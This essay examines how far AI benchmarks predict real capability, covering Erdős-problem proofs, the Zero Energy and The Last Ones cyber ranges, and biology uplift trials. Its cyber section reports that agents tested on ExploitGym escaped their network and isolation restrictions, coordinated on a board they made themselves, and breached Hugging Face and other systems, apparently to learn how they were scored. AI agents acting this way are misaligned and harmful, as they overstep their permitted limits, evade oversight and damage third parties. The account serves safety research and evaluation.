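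ARC-AGI-3 is closer to research than most benchmarks in one respect, because nobody tells the player what counts as success. But the designers know, and a program can score any number of games. ARC Prize keeps the games behind its main scores private, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them, but its developer could have trained it on thousands of similar games. Astra's low action count covers only its practice within a game, while Chollet's definition also counts practice beforehand. People also bring years of experience to the games, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair to them, but it doesn't establish that Astra learns as efficiently as a person.

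### Problems nobody has solved

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, originally included only problems with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a 98% score on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Researchers have to use open problems to test whether a model can find something nobody knows.

This requires checking that the problems are open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, had missed those papers, and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

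Within a year, AI systems were solving problems with no known solution. It was still hard to tell how often they succeeded, because companies announced successes but seldom failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed a list of problems in advance. Bloom looked for the hardest and most interesting of the 652 Erdős problems open in August 2026, and chose 68. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal.

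The model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two of Anthropic's Claude models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, and across all attempts it solved five. Those attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Most of the 63 problems Astra did not solve had between two and five attempts each.

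The contrast between 98% and 3% comes partly from the difference between known and unknown answers, but also from Bloom's choice of exceptionally hard problems and the need to write proofs in Lean, which can take far more work than finding them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an AI solution to another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still fail the benchmark.

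One of Astra's five solutions, short enough to outline here, concerns networks of points joined by lines. A tree is a connected network with no loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must contain every possible tree with k points, provided n is at least k.

Astra's proof works by listing the network's n points in every possible order and, in each ordering, marking every point joined to the first by a line. If the network has m lines, there are 2m(n − 1)! marks, because each point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings and the numbers of lines at all the points add up to 2m. The harder part of the proof shows that if the network lacks some tree with k points, there can be at most (k − 2)n! marks. So 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which simplifies to m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more lines than that must contain every tree with k points.

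Mathematicians had worked on this conjecture for over sixty years and proved many special cases, so the proof was evidently hard to find, even though it is short. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a new result need not contain a significant new idea. A small change to a known method that everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem, and experts can need a long time to tell whether a proof is such a change or a significant new idea.

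### The proof of Erdős problem 1196

Mathematicians have had longer to study an AI proof from spring 2026, which solved Erdős problem 1196. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {6, 10, 30} is not, because 6 divides 30. Mathematicians measure the size of a primitive set A by adding up a small quantity for each number a in it:

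f(A) = sum of 1 / (a log a)

In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in a primitive set is large, f(A) can exceed 1 only slightly, by an amount that shrinks to zero as the smallest number grows. Jared Lichtman had proved the best earlier limit, about 1.399. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture using a method suggested by the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Lichtman and Terence Tao are among the paper's eight authors.

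The method starts from a large number and keeps dividing until it reaches 1. For example, 12 can go to 4, then 2, then 1. Each number in such a chain divides all the earlier ones, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them.

The divisor at each step is random. The chain divides n by q with probability Λ(q) / log n. The von Mangoldt function Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. From 12, there are three possibilities:

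| Divide 12 by | Next number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12 = 28% |
| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12 = 28% |
| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12 = 44% |

The probabilities add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. This works for every number, since each can be broken down into primes in exactly one way.

Now imagine one litre of water that starts among arbitrarily large numbers and flows down to 1, splitting at each number according to these probabilities. With a suitable arrangement of the flow, the amount passing through each large number n is very close to 1 / (n log n) litres. No drop can pass through two members of a primitive set, so the amounts passing through its members add up to at most one litre. For a primitive set A of large numbers, that total is almost exactly f(A), so f(A) can barely exceed 1.

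Earlier work had in effect used a chain that always divides by the largest prime factor, so 12 could only go to 4. Alexeev and colleagues note that nobody seems to have tried the random version since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years, compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of their habits and sense of style. The von Mangoldt function is standard in number theory, but using it here was new.

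GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of the conjecture in an autonomous run. Mathematicians then did much to turn the proof into a general method. Tao conjectured that a flow with exactly balanced amounts exists, George Lowther proved that it does, and Will Sawin and Kevin Barreto independently found a formula for it. The mathematicians also used GPT-5.4 Pro to help find a shorter proof of a related conjecture, and one of their main contributions was the idea of a downward chain. The finished method solved a second problem from 1966 and a revised version of another well-known conjecture. Tao thought the AI's proof had inadvertently revealed a closer connection between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit, and that this mattered well beyond this problem.

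The result was certainly new to the world. It is less clear whether the AI produced a new concept. Its proof contained a trick that mathematicians found fruitful, but humans recognised how general the trick was and gave it much of its present form.

### Checking 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems.

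OpenAI made its first corrections within a day, withdrawing three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI revised another 14, and that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same share in late November, so there is no sign that formal checking has progressed much.

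For the rest, people have to check the proofs by reading them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. The proofs are often hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. If a proof is correct but experts can't follow it, it still settles the question but gives them little to build on.

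A Lean proof can also leave doubt, because Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, and somebody still has to check that this is the statement in the paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

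Bloom chose his 68 problems before OpenAI released its results, so the overlap with his list is a useful check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many in OpenAI's release. This count includes every known solution, whoever found it and whatever it cost, so it can't be compared directly with Astra's score of 3%. But it shows that a low score can quickly become a poor guide to what AI systems can do.

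It is also unclear how much people helped. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland, who thinks people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

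### What is left of Scholl's claim

The Erdős problems do not fit Scholl's description of benchmark tasks as simple, because nobody knew how to solve them. The claim that benchmarks never require novel thought is therefore false, at least if finding a proof that experts had failed to find for sixty years counts as novel thought. The claim that AI systems succeed only where people have already succeeded is also false. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's results on open problems as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

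But mathematicians know what would count as a solution to each of these problems, and Scholl already ranked such problems below those for which nobody can say this in advance. Developers can also reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, so mathematics is one of the fields where he would expect AI to do unusually well.

This leaves a narrower claim, that AI systems may be much worse at problems without a known solution criterion. Success in mathematics is only weak evidence against this claim. The First Proof project is an example, even though people grade the answers instead of Lean. Mathematicians contribute problems that they have solved in their own research but not published, and the shadow evaluations of AI research similarly use unpublished questions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in First Proof's second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on 7 of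 the 10 problems. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed on both of their questions. The studies used different models and standards, but the mathematical problems also stated exactly what the systems had to prove, while the AI research agents had to decide what would count as good evidence.

### Solving problems and finding them

In much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find the question, because it gives every model the statement to prove. To explain this omission, they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says he often finds it much harder to identify the key lemmas (intermediate results used to prove a larger one) than to prove them.

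Litt's remark can also support the opposite conclusion. To prove a hard conjecture on its own, a model has to find the lemmas itself, which means choosing intermediate questions without a rule for which ones will help. This is a limited form of question-finding, because the final proof shows whether the choices worked. Still, it's hard to see how a system could solve such a problem without some ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing.

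The reuse of AI's techniques is stronger evidence of new ideas, because an argument that only rearranged what experts already knew would be less likely to help solve other problems. The method behind problem 1196 is one technique that has been reused. Quanta Magazine describes another AI proof, which used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

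But some of the ideas that seemed new came from other people. OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August, and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited the arguments to OpenAI's model. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. One of those papers was by Stephen Miller, who accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his research. It is therefore risky to assume that a new result contains a new idea before specialists have read the proof.

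Physics provides less encouraging evidence. In October, OpenAI claimed that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical framework behind particle physics. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, examined the material in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. He found few of the new ideas that he thinks the subject needs, and he disputes supporters' claim that the work solves half of the prize problem. Woit is a harsh critic of the whole release, and his assessment is one expert's first reaction to 1,147 pages. But the dispute is partly about whether OpenAI's model proved the statement that physicists care about, and that question cannot be settled using Lean.

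There is therefore fairly good evidence, at least in mathematics, that AI can find new techniques, but much weaker evidence that it can find new questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that they suggested the model had posed these problems itself, and that OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked.

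Posing a question that turns out to matter is much harder than simply posing one. Many of Erdős's questions became important because other mathematicians spent decades on them and developed new methods along the way. It will take years to find out whether any question from an AI system leads to new methods in the same way.

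## Cyber-attack exercises and intrusions into real systems

Cyberattacks are easy to score because it is usually clear at once whether they have worked. Testers have built exercises ranging from a single flawed program to a simulated company. In July 2026, AI models also broke into a real company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing them, so we can compare what models do in exercises with what they have done outside them.

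### One flaw or a whole network

A capture-the-flag challenge, in which the attacker must retrieve hidden text, usually tests one skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has challenges at four levels of difficulty, the highest of which is meant for experts. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

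AISI also calculates time horizons from small, self-contained tasks of this kind. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt. AISI limits how much text a model can read and write on each task because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also suggests that capture-the-flag challenges may soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

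Real attacks often take dozens of steps across many machines. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to combine them or recover from their own mistakes. If an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, an attacker with a 90% chance at each step completes the attack 3% of the time (0.9³²), while a 99% chance at each step raises that to 72%. Real agents can retry a step, and some steps are much harder than others, but a score of 90% on single challenges can still make a model look far more dangerous than it is. A rise from 90% to 99% can also matter far more than it appears to.

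A cyber range tests the whole sequence of steps in an attack, using a simulated network of computers that the attacker has to work through one after another. AISI describes its early ranges as chains of weaknesses planted by experts, with the attacker starting with access to the network. These ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

Each of these omissions makes the exercise easier. Defenders can shut an intruder out halfway through, so an attacker who might be noticed has to work more slowly or try fewer things. Planted weaknesses also help the attacker because they guarantee a way in. An attacker who knows this can keep searching, without having to decide when to give up and move to another target.

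### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so a model that doesn't finish still gets a score for its progress. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

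Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. The table also includes Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI built later.

| Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
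| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Average progress on The Last Ones rose more gradually than completions. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three completions and six could easily be due to chance.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

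The results may also understate what the models could do, because they were still getting further with more text to read and write when they reached AISI's limit. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the institute's other early range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

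### A range with no planted route

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the attacker has to take control of the research part of the network. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and took advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They gave it stronger protections than The Last Ones and did not deliberately include a way through them, so nobody knew whether it could be solved.

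AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

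The models had a goal but no hints about how to reach it. AISI saw them form hypotheses, test them with experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. Unlike in The Last Ones, the models had no guarantee that a way in existed, which answers one of the objections to that exercise. What the models did also counts against Adam Scholl's claim that benchmark tasks never require a new idea, as do the AI proofs of open Erdős problems.

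GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on Irregular's single network-attack challenges, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The two organisations' tests differ in many ways, but we would expect this pattern if small differences on single steps add up over a long attack.

Zero Energy is also unrealistic in some ways. It ran automatic protection software but had no security team, human or AI. One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and lacked the real users, old systems and cloud services that most companies have. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which would normally hinder an attacker.

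A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details, according to AISI's explanation, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the models can break in from outside. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and from inside separately in the next version.

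The models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, which shows that they are reliable on this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate there were only 75%, it would have had about a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But every run attacked the same network, so together they are a sample of one for predicting what share of companies a model could break into.

### What a security team would change

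A defender matters more the longer an attack takes. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance, an invented figure, of noticing an intruder in any given hour. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would go unnoticed about 1% of the time, and one lasting 15.4 hours about 20% of the time. The Jakarta Post gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably its quickest run, and an attack that short would go unnoticed about 59% of the time. The real chance of detection would be higher for a noisy attacker than for a careful one, but models can become more dangerous to defended networks by getting faster, even if they get no better at hiding.

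There is some evidence that models are not getting much better at avoiding detection. On Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, so the two testers evidently use different standards for the term.

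Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the Zero Energy result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to Help Net Security, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. This is his judgement, based on the security the NCSC commonly sees, and nobody has measured that share.

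Measuring AI's ability to break into real systems would require tests on live networks. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, which describes trials of advanced models in cyber defence, warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use. An organisation could let AI agents and professional human testers attack the same live systems separately while its security staff worked as usual. This would show how many serious weaknesses each group found, how many of their reports were false alarms and how often the staff detected their attacks. Repeating the trial at randomly chosen organisations would show how much the results depend on the target.

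### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked a live network, although no one had planned it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which agents exploit software weaknesses to retrieve a flag. The company had reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but they got around both restrictions.

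They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one. They also obtained a limited amount of private data and login credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents had earlier taken over a customer's application on Modal, an AI cloud platform, and they later gained full administrative access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

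Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the company had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had set up themselves. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

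Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood Research estimates that Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity.

The benchmark helped cause the attack. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible because the weakness in the task could not be exploited in the way the task required. The agents seldom gave up. Early on, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online.

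OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include that check, so breaking into a company did not change the agents' scores on ExploitGym. As on SWE-bench, some of the failures on the 198 unsolved tasks came from faults in the tasks, so those failures are not evidence of a limit on the models' hacking ability.

### How much the intrusion shows about transfer

The attack on Hugging Face included most of what the ranges leave out. The agents started outside the company, nobody had planted a route for them, and the company had people defending it. The attack therefore shows that models can succeed outside exercises. About two months earlier, AISI had said that its tests could not show how models' abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

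The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced it had caught and contained the attack five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's staff therefore stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, but only after the agents had reached many of the company's servers.

OpenAI's own staff took longer. An agent left its first message on the company's systems on 12 May, and one internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. Staff who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. An alert on 19 July, nearly ten weeks after the first message, led OpenAI to uncover the full extent of the activity. This is weak evidence that the agents could hide from a capable security team, because one team had already noticed some of the activity and because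 the agents started inside OpenAI's systems, where the company expected them to behave like hackers.

The agents had other advantages that AISI's tests don't give. In a range, one agent works alone on a fixed budget. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and Wijk and colleagues found that they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. OpenAI says the agents behind most of the attack also used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning. A criminal with one agent and a few hundred dollars might get much less far. But nobody was directing these agents to attack Hugging Face, and a skilled person directing them might have made them more effective.

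We can't calculate a success rate from the incident. The 700 agents could use each other's discoveries, so they don't count as 700 separate attempts. The published accounts also don't give the number of organisations that agents probed without getting in. A successful attack on one company would look much the same to outsiders whether the agents had tried only that company (a 100% success rate) or had also failed at 49 others (a 2% success rate).

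Hugging Face was also an unusual target. The agents went there because they thought it might have information about their benchmark, and they found login details that some of its users had accidentally made public. The company also handles many files from strangers, which gives attackers extra ways to reach its systems. An attack there is therefore a poor guide to how the same agents would do against a randomly chosen company, let alone a power station.

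The investigation covered mainly 7 to 13 July and missed a small part of the agents' activity. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the large volume of material, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they mention in the report.

AISI also had an incident during a cyber evaluation. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents with internet access took sustained action against real people in a small number of runs, beyond what their task allowed, and describes this as one of several incidents across the sector. Such cases show that agents under test sometimes attack real targets, but they are of little use for estimating how often agents succeed, because developers have more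 reason to investigate and disclose an attack that did damage than one that failed.

### Which targets the exercises misjudge

The exercises have probably understated what models can do against weakly defended networks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy in every attempt, yet OpenAI found that Sol agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, reproduced part of the attack and copied some private data. The agents were building on another model's discoveries, so this doesn't show that Sol could have broken in alone. But Sol did pose a threat to real companies, despite failing Zero Energy.

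Attackers can also choose their targets, while a model in a range has to attack the network it is given. Suppose a model can break into 2% of companies. A criminal who uses it against 100 companies has an 87% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A range that is more secure than most real networks will therefore understate the threat from ransomware gangs, who can make money from almost any company they get into.

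A better model may also become available to people its developer would have refused. Help Net Security quotes Haigh's estimate that models anyone can download will probably match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. AISI's results with safeguards switched off currently overstate what most people can do with the public version of Astra. If Haigh is right, those results will by then be closer to what criminals can do.

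A completed range is more likely to overstate a model's ability against well-defended targets with an alert security team. AISI's published results come from ranges without such a team, Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion, and Hugging Face's staff contained an attack by hundreds of agents. This matters most for forecasts of catastrophe, which usually involve particular targets, such as a power grid, so the attacker can't move on to an easier one. But the evidence is thin, and faster models will give defenders less time to respond. A range with experienced defenders who don't know when or whether an attack is coming would be a much better test.

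## Biology tests and laboratory work

Testers can have a model carry out a full cyberattack on a simulated company, but they cannot safely ask a model or a volunteer to make a biological weapon, so they mostly give models written questions about laboratory work. A high score shows that a model knows some of what a person would need to know to make a weapon. In 2025, researchers ran a randomised trial with a harmless procedure to test whether high-scoring models help beginners do the laboratory work itself.

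### Written questions about laboratory problems

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), made by SecureBio, a US non-profit. Its questions cover practical problems in virology experiments, such as why an experiment failed and how to fix it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. In the version the report describes, 172 of the 279 questions require images.

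Models do far better on the test than individual experts. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts, who each answered a portion of the test, averaged 22%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

However, a test-taker can know a lot and still score low. Some of SecureBio's tests use a multiple-response format, in which a test-taker has to select every correct answer. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 80% of the time gets only 33% of such questions completely right (0.8⁵).

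Biosecurity specialists worry about these scores because people normally learn troubleshooting through years of laboratory experience. If a model can supply that knowledge, someone with little training might be able to make a pathogen. According to Hindustan Times, results like these influenced developers' decisions to strengthen their safeguards.

This argument assumes that a beginner can get the knowledge out of the model. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested that assumption on eight sets of biology tasks that people can do at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. Most participants (89.6%) said safeguards gave them little difficulty.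 But models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all they could from the models.

### What a written answer leaves out

Making a pathogen also takes manual skill, suitable materials and equipment, a lot of time, and the ability to recover when an experiment fails. Written tests cover only the last of these, and only partly, because each question describes a problem that an expert has already noticed and put in technical terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and then ask about them.

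OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that existing benchmarks often use images that scientists selected for their papers, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

Someone whose experiment has failed also has to decide what to try next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics, gave AI agents everything the laboratory knew at the time, and asked them to choose the next step. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test is small, and it treats the laboratory's own decision as the right answer,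 even though another choice might have worked just as well.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

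Of the five tasks, the middle three formed a core series resembling the way a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. Participants received goals without instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The models were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's leading models in mid-2025, with their safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used the models.

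| Task | Internet only | With language models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

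Only four people with models and five without them completed the core sequence. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days earlier on average.

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step than of the other group. Anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than 22 separate comparisons would be.

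### Why nine completions settle so little

When success is rare, the uncertainty in the ratio between two groups depends mainly on how many people succeeded, not on how many took part. With four successes in one group and five in the other, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly

√(1/4 + 1/5) = 0.67

Dividing and multiplying the observed ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.67) ≈ 3.7 gives a 95% interval of 0.21 to 2.9, close to the 0.24 to 2.62 that Hong and colleagues calculated with a more exact method. The result is compatible with models making completion about a quarter as likely, making no difference, or making it more than twice as likely. With ten times as many completions in the same proportion, the interval would have been about 0.52 to 1.20, which would have ruled out a doubling.

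If models doubled the chance of completing the sequence, from 4% to 8%, there would still be an 18% chance in a trial of this size that the group with models had no more completions than the other group.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more completions. They planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rate of 6.6% without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A rough calculation using their planning assumptions suggests that they would have needed about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

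The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

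Judging from the trial, mid-2025 models probably helped beginners a little with individual tasks. They could have had no effect, but an average effect much larger than 2.6 times is unlikely.

### What the trial says about written tests

The trial checks whether scores on the written tests predict how much models help people in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on the VCT and similar benchmarks. As in METR's first randomised trial with software developers, models with strong benchmark scores did not clearly help people do the work.

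The result also contrasts with Zhang's. The lowest plausible benefit in Zhang's computer tasks (2.63 times) is slightly above the highest plausible benefit for a typical laboratory task (2.62 times), though the figures are not strictly comparable because the two studies had different tasks and participants. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

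Participants in this trial could switch between models whenever they liked, so it provides only one data point and cannot show how uplift changes as VCT scores rise. To find that out, researchers would have to give different groups models with different scores and see whether the better-scoring models helped more.

It also provides little evidence about experts. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions, and that experienced people can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Beginners often can't do this. An expert might therefore get more out of the same model, but also needs less help.

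The trial also does not show whether anyone could make a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate, which made it easier than a real attempt. But it was also harder in some ways, because participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help and had to stop after eight weeks, restrictions that a determined person would not face.

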